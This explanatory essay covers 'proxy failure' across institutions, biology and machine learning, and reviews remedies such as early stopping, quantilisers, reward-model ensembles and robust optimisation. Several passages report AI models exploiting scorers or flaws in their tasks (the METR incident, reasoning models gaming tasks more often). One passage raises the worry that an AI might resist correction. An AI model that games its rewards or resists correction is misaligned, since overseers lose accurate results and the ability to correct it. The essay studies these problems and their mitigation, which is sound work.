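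According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. They could also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would help distinguish a model that learned to exploit scorers during training from one that first found the opportunity during a test.

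## Whether the cases in different fields share one cause

METR's proposed experiments would look for the cause of a single incident, whereas John and colleagues claim that rat bounties, school tests, drug addiction and peacocks' tails are all examples of one phenomenon, which they call "proxy failure". In their account, basing rewards or selection on an imperfect proxy always creates pressure that tends to push the proxy away from the goal. If they are right, evidence from one field could help predict what will happen in another, which it may not do if the cases only look alike.

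### Four roles and two conditions

John and colleagues describe every case in the same terms. A regulator pursues a goal by giving agents feedback based on a proxy that the agents produce.

| Case | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat bounty | Colonial government | Fewer rats | People who deliver tails | Tails |
| Academic research | Funders and universities | Good research | Researchers | Publication measures |
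| Addiction | The brain's system for prioritising behaviour | The person's well-being | Neural representations of possible actions | Dopamine signals |
| Mate choice | Peahens | Healthy offspring | Peacocks | Plumage |

An agent in this sense must have more than one way to produce the proxy, but it need not be conscious or even active.

They give three reasons why regulators have to rely on imperfect proxies. First, the goal may be impossible to observe. Hanoi could not keep a continuous count of its living rats, and even a perfect count would not have shown whom to pay. Second, regulators cannot foresee everything agents might do. Third, a regulator that wants to choose consistently has to rank its options on a single scale, which may combine many measurements but always loses some information.

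Consistency requires a single scale. Suppose, for example, that a funder compares three projects and prefers whichever is better on two of three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | A | B | C |
| Novelty | B | C | A |
| Usefulness | C | A | B |

Project A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the funder cannot say which is best without a way to combine the criteria.

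According to John and colleagues, pressure towards failure arises when two conditions hold. Feedback based on the proxy must have consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do not all serve the goal equally well. Hanoi's bounty on rat tails paid people for killing rats in the sewers, which served the goal, but also for farming rats, which worked against it. It paid nothing for clearing away rubbish, which would also have served the goal.

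The pressure does not always lead to failure. Some proxies depend so directly on the goal that agents cannot fake them, and some agents care about the goal itself. The regulator may also face competition. For example, a firm whose bonuses reward useless work loses money until it changes the bonuses or closes. John and colleagues expect failure to last longest where regulators face few such constraints.

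### Failure without intention

A proxy can fail without anyone gaming it. In drug addiction, for example, the competing "agents" are patterns of brain activity, which cannot plan to cheat. One of the brain's proxies for how much an action is worth is dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. Bursts of dopamine normally follow unexpected rewards and strengthen the connections between cells that led to them. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain overvalues taking the drug. The brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the person needs larger doses and gets less reward from everything else.

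The description of addiction as proxy failure is new, but the neuroscience behind this account was already well established. In a commentary, the psychiatrist George Ainslie pointed out that the same reward process drives both healthy and addictive choices. He proposed telling the preferences behind them apart by how long they last, since addictive preferences are temporary and a person's real goals outlast them.

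In evolution, selection can have the same effect as deliberate cheating, without any intent to cheat. Many female birds and fish prefer redder males, whose colour usually comes from pigments that may indicate good health. Some male fish have evolved the ability to make other red pigments, which may take less effort to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that make the same pigment look brighter. These traits spread because males that happened to look redder had more offspring.

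A similar process can shape newborn animals. One researcher watched 18 newborn opossums compete for 13 of their mother's teats. The slowest die, so the race favours newborns with strong forearms, even if they are less healthy overall.

The peacock's tail, which appears in the title of John and colleagues' paper, is a more doubtful example. On one theory, only a fit male can sustain a large tail, so the tail remains a reliable guide to fitness. The biologist Ronald Fisher proposed instead that a peahen that preferred small tails would have small-tailed sons that other peahens rejected, so large tails could persist even if they were no guide to health. John and colleagues compare this to Princeton University's attempt to stop grade inflation on its own. Other universities did not follow, students ranked Princeton lower, and it gave up.

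Even under Fisher's theory, the tail is a failed proxy only if the goal is healthy offspring. Another commentator, Nonacs, argued that a peahen's true goal includes having attractive sons, in which case the tail works well. John and colleagues accepted this view as valid and replied that there is no single correct goal, because failure is always relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent. This is reasonable, but it means two observers can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a case is a failure.

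### Hierarchies of proxies

One level's proxy is often the goal of the level below. Suppose a company wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by the number of phone calls they make. Staff then cut calls short and lose sales. Falling revenue gives the head of department a reason to change how staff are judged, and if nobody does, the company may go bankrupt. John and colleagues call this a "proxy cascade", in which competition at the top limits failure at every level below.

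The limit can be loose. Wells Fargo, for example, survived more than a decade of improper sales practices.

A higher level can also benefit when a proxy fails at a lower level. Sweetness is a proxy for energy in food, but the artificial sweetener aspartame is about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so the small amount needed to sweeten food supplies very little energy. People who want to eat less sugar choose it for this reason. Food companies can similarly exploit their customers' cravings for profit.

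John and colleagues' account covers suboptimisation as well as poor measures. McKean's delivery department measured its own costs correctly and still made the firm worse off. John and colleagues would treat those costs as the firm's proxy for profit and call the result proxy failure. That is consistent, but using one term for both problems makes it harder to see that the department needed wider responsibilities, not a more accurate measure.

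### Competition to publish

Academic publishing is a useful test case because researchers often care about producing true and relevant research and still complain that competition prevents them from doing so. Universities and funders also want such research, but they judge researchers partly by how many papers they publish and by the impact factors of the journals. A journal's impact factor reflects how often other papers cite its recent articles.

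Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, explains why these measures are imperfect. Editors cannot know whether a result will replicate, and they can consult only a few reviewers. Journals also publish positive findings more readily than negative ones, so a researcher's publication record depends partly on whether their results were positive.

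Braganza builds on a 2016 model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which research methods spread because successful researchers train the next generation. Nobody in the model changes methods in response to incentives. In an invented example, careful laboratories publish two papers a year, of which 90% are right, and hasty ones publish three, of which 50% are right. In each generation, new laboratories copy old ones in proportion to the number of papers the old ones publish.

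| Generation | Hasty laboratories | Papers per laboratory | Correct papers per laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 2.10 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 46% | 2.46 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 86% | 2.86 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 3.00 | 1.50 |

The number of papers rises while the number of correct ones falls, although no laboratory ever changes how it works. The harm depends on the figures. If 70% of the hasty laboratories' papers were right, each would produce 2.1 correct papers a year, more than the 1.8 from a careful laboratory. The number of papers would still become a less reliable guide, but science would gain correct results. (Readers would also have more wrong ones to weed out.)

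Braganza combines this kind of selection with an economic model in which people also care about the goal. Selection alone would push everyone towards practices that serve only the proxy. In the combined model, people's concern for the goal can limit this shift, but competition can still prevent them from pursuing a goal they all share, an outcome Braganza calls "lock-in".

These models show that proxy failure could arise in this way, but not that it has. Smaldino and McElreath assume that researchers can always find practices that raise output at the expense of rigour, which is much the same as assuming that the proxy can be raised without serving the goal. Braganza also cites evidence that a substantial share of published research cannot be replicated. This suggests a problem, but a low replication rate at one time does not show that research was more reliable before universities began to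 count papers.

Watve, another commentator, objected that John and colleagues had not adequately covered academia, where he thought proxy failure was much more advanced than they described. He named three further effects:

- Proxy complementarity: several groups gain from inflating the same proxy. Authors and journals both benefit from a higher impact factor, and funders may too.
- Proxy exploitation: outsiders profit from a proxy. Watve's example is commercial publishers with profit margins of 20% to 40%.
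- Predatory proxies: the proxy replaces the goal altogether.

John and colleagues welcomed these ideas and said they had written little about academia partly because they had covered it elsewhere. They doubted that the proxy had fully replaced the goal in academia, since so many academics were complaining about it.

### Simple rules and subjective judgement

The psychologist Bruce Burns raised a different problem, which is that some proxies sometimes give the wrong answer but do not seem to get worse with use. People often replace a hard question with an easier one, for instance when they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Similarly, doctors can choose a treatment for heart-attack patients by answering at most three yes-or-no questions.

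This is compatible with the theory, because these rules usually involve no feedback that rewards anyone for raising the proxy. Burns suggested another reason, that doctors and hospitals want much the same thing, whereas in Hanoi officials wanted fewer rats and residents wanted an income. He concluded that the remedy may be to align people's goals rather than find a better proxy. John and colleagues agreed that shared goals help, but preferred to limit their theory to proxies that form a numerical scale. Burns's explanation fits Hanoi well but not Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which choosing the highest-scoring of many answers eventually lowered the quality of the answers chosen, although nobody involved had a conflicting goal.

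Replacing proxies with personal judgement can make assessment less fair. David Haig, an evolutionary biologist, argued that clear criteria are easier for the people being assessed to game, but vague criteria make it easier for the assessor to be unfair. He gave the example of grading, where students ask for detailed marking schemes that they can then work to, and teachers defend their freedom to judge. But teachers who depend on good reviews from students also have a reason to give good grades. In their response, John and colleagues mostly addressed his point about clear criteria and gaming. Anyone who proposes abolishing a measure should also consider the bias it may have been limiting.

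José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist, argued that the problem is often the goal itself, because no measure can capture justice or holiness. He added that institutions such as churches last for centuries even though following their rules does not make people holy. John and colleagues replied that an imperfect proxy for a worthwhile goal may still be worth improving. The longevity of such institutions also suggests that competition and selection do not reliably remove failing proxies.

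### A shared mechanism or a shared description

The examples are a biased sample, because John and colleagues list proxies that someone claimed had failed and have no comparable list of proxies that worked. Suppose 1,000 targets all carry rewards and can all be gamed, but only 100 do harm. Someone who collects 30 of the harmful ones will find that every case meets both of John and colleagues' conditions, but the 900 harmless targets meet them too. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, optimising an imperfect reward eventually lowered the true reward in only about a fifth of experiments.

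John and colleagues suggest that the more complex a system is, the less likely it is that raising the proxy is also the best way to serve the goal, but say that this "remains to be rigorously tested". Their argument's other weak point is that they give no measure of complexity and no threshold for a system being "sufficiently complex". Anyone can therefore explain a failure afterwards by saying that the system was complex enough, or a success by saying that some constraint must have held. Lowering LDL cholesterol with statins saved lives, even though the human body is far more complex than a rat bounty.

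In their response, John and colleagues distinguish "closed" failure, in which pursuing the proxy makes it a worse measure, from "open" failure, in which the proxy was poor for some other reason. Relying more on the proxy may help in an open case but tends to do harm in a closed one. Their original theory covered only closed failure, but one of their leading examples, monetary policy, may not fit, because in Britain deregulation probably did more than targeting to break the link between money and spending. Kerr's university, which hoped for good teaching but rewarded research, used the wrong measure from the start. John and colleagues also admit that a small change in the definition of the goal can move a case from open to closed.

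John and colleagues acknowledge that existing mathematical models mostly apply to single fields, and that it is unclear what a general model would look like. They relate Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms to their own. But an employer who hires a lucky applicant and a villager who farms rats have little in common beyond being described in the same terms.

The biologist Keith Harris showed how to make the theory more precise, at least for animal signals. His framework compares how quickly three things change: how much animals invest in a signal, the cost of producing more of it, and how strongly other animals prefer it. If the cost stays fixed and preferences adjust quickly, a costly signal can remain reliable. If the cost falls faster than investment rises, even costly signals should eventually inflate. Biologists could in principle test this prediction by measuring these rates.

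A general version would need a quantity that researchers can measure in any field before they know the result. One candidate is the effort needed to raise the proxy by a shortcut, divided by the effort needed to raise it by serving the goal. John and colleagues suspect that shortcuts often take less effort, and the Texas schools fit this idea. Moving weak pupils into special education was probably easier for schools trying to reach the higher rating than for schools trying to avoid the bottom one, and low-scoring pupils lost out only in the first group.

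To test for a shared mechanism, researchers could choose a sample of targets before knowing how they turned out, record this ratio and the size of the rewards, and track the goal with held-out measures. They would use the data from schools to estimate how the ratio affects the divergence between proxy and goal, then apply that rule without adjustment to predict what happens in hospitals or with reward models. They could also make shortcuts harder, for example through audits, while keeping the rewards the same, and check whether divergence shrinks by the predicted amount. If the rule from schools worked elsewhere, the cases would very probably share a mechanism, but if every field needed its own rule, "proxy failure" would be a useful description of several different problems.

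## Methods for limiting the damage and how well they have been tested

Audits that make shortcuts harder are a practical remedy and would also help to test John and colleagues' theory. Other remedies reduce the pressure to optimise the proxy, make the optimiser allow for the proxy's errors, or hold each part of a system responsible for more of the overall result. Researchers have tested several of these on machine-learning systems, but most of the advice for institutions comes from case studies and argument.

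### Better measures

If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, science, art and physical education don't affect it. Manheim (2023) argues in *Building less-flawed metrics* that even rough measures of the missing subjects would reduce the pressure to drop them. Extra measures help much less if people can exploit them all in the same way. For example, staff who alter answer sheets in two subjects can also do it in five. More tests also leave less time for lessons.

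Officials often combine several measures into a composite score, but people can pursue that score just as they would a single measure. Suppose a school's rating is the average of its exam mark, attendance rate and parents' satisfaction, each out of 100. A month of staff time could add 1 point to the exam mark through better teaching, 2 points to attendance through visits to families, or 6 points to satisfaction through a party just before the survey. The party raises the rating most, and each measure added to the score could be another that is easy to raise. If the school instead had to reach a minimum on every measure, parties could not make up for poor teaching, though staff might then concentrate on whichever minimum they were about to miss.

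Composites can also mislead without any gaming. Suppose richer pupils average 80 in district A and 75 in district B, while poorer pupils average 60 in A and 55 in B. If a fifth of A's pupils and four-fifths of B's are richer, A averages 64 and B averages 71, so B ranks higher even though both groups do better in A.

Manheim also discusses keeping a measure secret, choosing it after people have acted, and giving its components random weights. These make gaming harder, but people may find them unfair, and they tend to work out a secret measure from who gets rewarded. His procedure for designing a measure has six steps:

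1. Understand the system and whom the measure will affect.
2. Identify the immediate and longer-term goals.
3. Decide which properties matter, such as cost, fairness and resistance to corruption.
4. List possible measures and what each would miss.
5. Plan how to use them, and imagine how they could fail.
6. Set a date to review them.

At the fifth step, a bank planning to reward staff for opening accounts would probably foresee that they might open accounts customers didn't want, and could decide to monitor repeat sales or customer satisfaction too. Manheim warns against trying to prevent every possible abuse. If a school does this by telling teachers how many hours to spend on each activity, they can no longer choose what would help their pupils most.

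Manheim reports no trial of the whole procedure. Two of its parts, audits and held-out measures, have better evidence behind them. Supervised retests exposed cheating in Chicago, and comparisons with unrewarded exams have revealed score inflation. Both cost money, and a held-out measure only works while nobody is rewarded for the results. Manheim cites England's phonics check for young children, which began as a way to find those at risk of struggling with reading and became a way to judge their teachers and schools.

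### Less pressure

A fixed target puts less pressure on a measure than a reward for every extra unit. Manheim expects salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a target to alienate fewer customers than those who must sell as much as possible. But people may treat a limit as a target. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, which may have left some crews more overworked than before. People also have no reason to improve further once they reach a target, which is an argument for taxing emissions instead of setting a quota. Weaker rewards are not always better. In the Indian teaching trial, individual bonuses seemed to produce more learning than shared ones.

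Early stopping runs the optimiser at full strength but stops it when a held-out measure starts to fall. In an invented example, a developer trains a language model to write solutions that another model approves of. Every 100 steps, the developer tests the language model on 1,000 problems with known answers that are not used in training.

| Training steps | Approval score (proxy) | Held-out problems solved |
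|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 62 | 48% |
| 200 | 70 | 55% |
| 300 | 76 | 54% |
| 400 | 81 | 58% |
| 500 | 85 | 56% |
| 600 | 88 | 53% |
| 700 | 91 | 49% |

The dip at 300 steps could easily be chance, since a result from 1,000 problems is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points. The developer therefore stops only after three checks in a row without a new best result. This happens at 700 steps, and the developer goes back to the copy saved at 400. That copy's true success rate is probably slightly below 58%, because choosing the best of eight results favours a lucky one. The developer should therefore test it again on fresh problems.

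Early stopping suits software because the developer can restore an earlier copy, whereas a school that discovers at the end of the year that it has over-optimised cannot undo the effect on its pupils. Maier and colleagues worry that an advanced AI system might resist correction once training had gone too far. They propose stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the system's capacity so that it cannot optimise beyond a certain point. But if, as they believe, nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, it is hard to say how large the margin should be.

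Another approach is regularisation, which here means penalising an optimiser for moving far from normal behaviour. Gao and colleagues tried a KL penalty when training against a reward model. At a given distance from the original model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it worked much like early stopping. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

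Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe a method called ORPO, which sets the strength of the penalty according to how far the designer trusts the proxy. It maximises

average proxy reward − σ√(1 − *r*²) × √χ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the normal behaviour, *r* is the correlation between proxy and goal under that behaviour, and χ² measures how much the new behaviour differs from the normal behaviour. With σ equal to 1, the penalty's weight is 0.44 when *r* is 0.9 and 0.92 when *r* is 0.4. The penalty also discourages unusual behaviour that would serve the goal.

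### Choosing at random among good options

A quantiliser is an agent that picks at random from, say, the top 10% of actions instead of taking the best one. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the intuition is that an agent needs more optimisation pressure to find a way to exploit its reward than to find the behaviour its designers want. Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

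The employer who hires from 10,000 applicants can use the same method. The table gives the expected ability of the person hired using each of the two tests described earlier. In the noisy test, luck counts as much as ability. The other test is exact, except that one applicant in a thousand gets a random, usually enormous score.

| Whom the employer hires | Noisy test | Test with rare faults |
|---|---|---|
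| The highest scorer | 2.72 | About 0 |
| Someone at random from the top 1% | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| Someone at random from the top 10% | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Someone at random from the whole pool | 0 | 0 |

When the test has rare faults, choosing at random from the top 1% of scorers protects the employer from them. With the noisy test, the score is still a good guide, so the highest scorer is the best choice, and choosing at random from the top 10% gives up more than half of the possible gain. An employer who doesn't know which kind of test it is has to weigh that loss against the risk of rare faults.

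*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that sees false rewards in some situations. The agent explores, then picks at random among the situations whose reward appears to exceed a threshold. If 1,000 situations appear to be worth at least 0.9 out of 1, but 100 of them are really worth nothing, the agent gets at least 0.81 on average, whereas an agent that seeks the highest apparent reward may get nothing. Randomising helps because the false rewards tend to be where an ordinary agent would go, and it would not help if they were scattered by chance.

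These results are about simplified models. Demski and Garrabrant ask where an agent would get a trustworthy set of actions to choose from, and how anyone would decide how much risk to accept. A designer who narrows the choice from the top 10% of actions to the top 1% will often see better results, and may keep narrowing it until the system suddenly fails. They add that a quantiliser that designs a successor has no particular reason to make it a quantiliser too.

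### Allowing for errors in the proxy

Developers can train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose three models score one answer 9, 8 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first answer has the higher average, but a cautious developer would compare the lowest scores and choose the second, in case the first answer's two high scores come from a mistake those models share.

Averaging helps if the models make different mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy's scores are close enough to the true ones on the original model's answers, the gain from training on the proxy carries over to the goal. It also calculates how quickly averaging more reward models closes the gap. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, analyse what happens when models' errors are correlated. In their formula, a pool of *m* equally good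 models picks the right one of two answers with probability

Φ(√(*m* / (σ²(1 + η(*m* − 1))))),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, σ² the variance of each model's error and η the correlation between errors. If σ² is 4, one model is right 69% of the time. Four models with independent errors are right 84% of the time, and 16 are right 98% of the time. If the correlation is 0.25, 16 models manage only 82%, and no number of models can exceed 84%.

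*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier work in which cautious ensembles substantially reduced over-optimisation, particularly when the human judgements were noisy, though some failures remained because every member made the same mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems from the average verdict of four models, including itself. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average verdict kept rising. Ensembles also take more computation to train or run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes, though some designs reduce this by sharing most of their parameters.

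Wang and colleagues used 200 problems with known answers to give each member of a pool its own weight, then tested the pool on another 1,119 problems. One of four small language models generated up to 200 answers to each problem, and they used the pool to choose among them. The table compares this method with the best simpler way of picking the highest-scoring answer.

| Model that wrote the answers | Accuracy without selection | Best simple selection | Weighted pool |
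|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2 | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5 | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Selecting at all produced most of the improvement, and the careful weighting added at most about 3 percentage points. In another test, on questions about images, Wang and colleagues varied the accuracy of an artificial proxy. When the proxy was very accurate, simply following it was almost the best policy. Ignoring it would have left the accuracy of the answers at about 63% to 66%, however good the proxy was. Wang and colleagues ran these tests on a single desktop graphics processor and describe their experiments as narrow.

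Robust optimisation prepares for the worst plausible error instead of averaging errors out. Liu and colleagues consider every possible goal that has a given correlation *r* with the proxy under normal behaviour, and look for the strategy with the best result in the worst case. If the average proxy reward rises by P standard deviations, the goal improves by at least

*r*P − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − P²)

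standard deviations, provided that the strategy does nothing the normal behaviour never includes. Suppose P is 1 and χ² is 2. If *r* is 0.9, the strategy improves the goal by at least 0.46. If *r* is 0.5, it could make the goal worse by 0.37.

Researchers tested the method on simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin doses and tomato watering, and on training a language model. It achieved better worst-case results than ORPO and similar results on the true reward. The better worst-case results are unsurprising, because the method optimises the worst case directly. A fairer test used 1,000 possible goals at each of several levels of correlation in the traffic and epidemic simulations. The robust strategies usually scored higher on average and varied less. In the language-model test, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly.

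The designer still has to guess *r*. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the task, but they know of no principled way to choose. A guess that is too low makes the system overcautious, and one that is too high makes the guarantee worthless.

### Wider responsibility

None of these methods helps when a department measures its own work perfectly but harms the rest of the firm. The firm can instead judge the department by its effect on the whole firm. For example, a software company could reward engineers for changes that still work well a year later, rather than for merged pull requests. That measure is less distorted, but its results come late and depend on other people's work, so engineers would bear more risk.

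Charging for side effects lets people keep using a local measure. Stockholm charged drivers to cross into or out of the city centre in a trial from January to July 2006. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, rose again when the trial ended and fell again when the charge became permanent in 2007. Because traffic changed each time the charge did, the charge was very probably the cause. Setting the right price is harder when the harm is difficult to value, as with McKean's soldiers and their grenades.

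Slack has a drawback too, because the repair workshop would have to turn away a ninth of its jobs to cut its average wait from nine hours to four. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an hour's delay harms the customers. The figures come from queueing theory, which is reliable when jobs arrive roughly as the model assumes.

### From machine learning to institutions

Sohl-Dickstein proposed adapting the remedies for overfitting to schools, markets and governments. He offered his examples as ideas rather than tested policies, and did not endorse all of them.

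| Remedy in machine learning | His version for institutions | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop early | Suspend trading when share prices become too volatile | Yes |
| Add randomness | Choose applicants for competitive schools or jobs partly by lot | Yes, for research grants |
| Penalise unusual behaviour | Charge court fees that rise with the square of an organisation's number of lawsuits | Apparently not |
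| Reduce capacity | Allow only ten people in any lobbying group | Apparently not |

China introduced automatic trading halts on 4 January 2016. Falling prices triggered halts that closed the market that day and again on 7 January, and regulators then suspended the scheme. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. People change their behaviour when they expect a halt, unlike a program in training, which doesn't react to its developer's plan to stop early. The halts also responded to share prices rather than to a held-out measure of whether the market was working well.

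Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some grants by lottery among applications that pass a quality check, a method that resembles quantilisation. In a survey of 126 applicants, 63% found a lottery acceptable, but most said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications. The survey could not show whether the lottery led to better research.

Sohl-Dickstein also argued that both less and more capacity can help, because a weak optimiser cannot do much damage and a very strong one may satisfy the proxy without sacrificing anything else, like his model with 10,000 parameters. Suppose a school needs 60 hours of teaching to get full marks in an arithmetic exam. If it has only 60 hours, it teaches no reading, and the value to its pupils is √60, or 7.7. If it has 100 hours, it can spend the other 40 on reading, which raises the value to 14.1.

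This works because the exam has a maximum mark and the school uses its spare time well. If marks had no upper limit, the school would spend all 100 hours on arithmetic, which would give a value of 10. More capable systems can also find shortcuts that weaker ones miss, as Pan and colleagues' larger traffic agents did. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open-source language models and found that training them to reason made them exploit flaws in their tasks 32% to 170% more often. Common precautions during use did not fully eliminate the problem. Sohl-Dickstein himself thought it would be a terrible idea to blindly make institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals.
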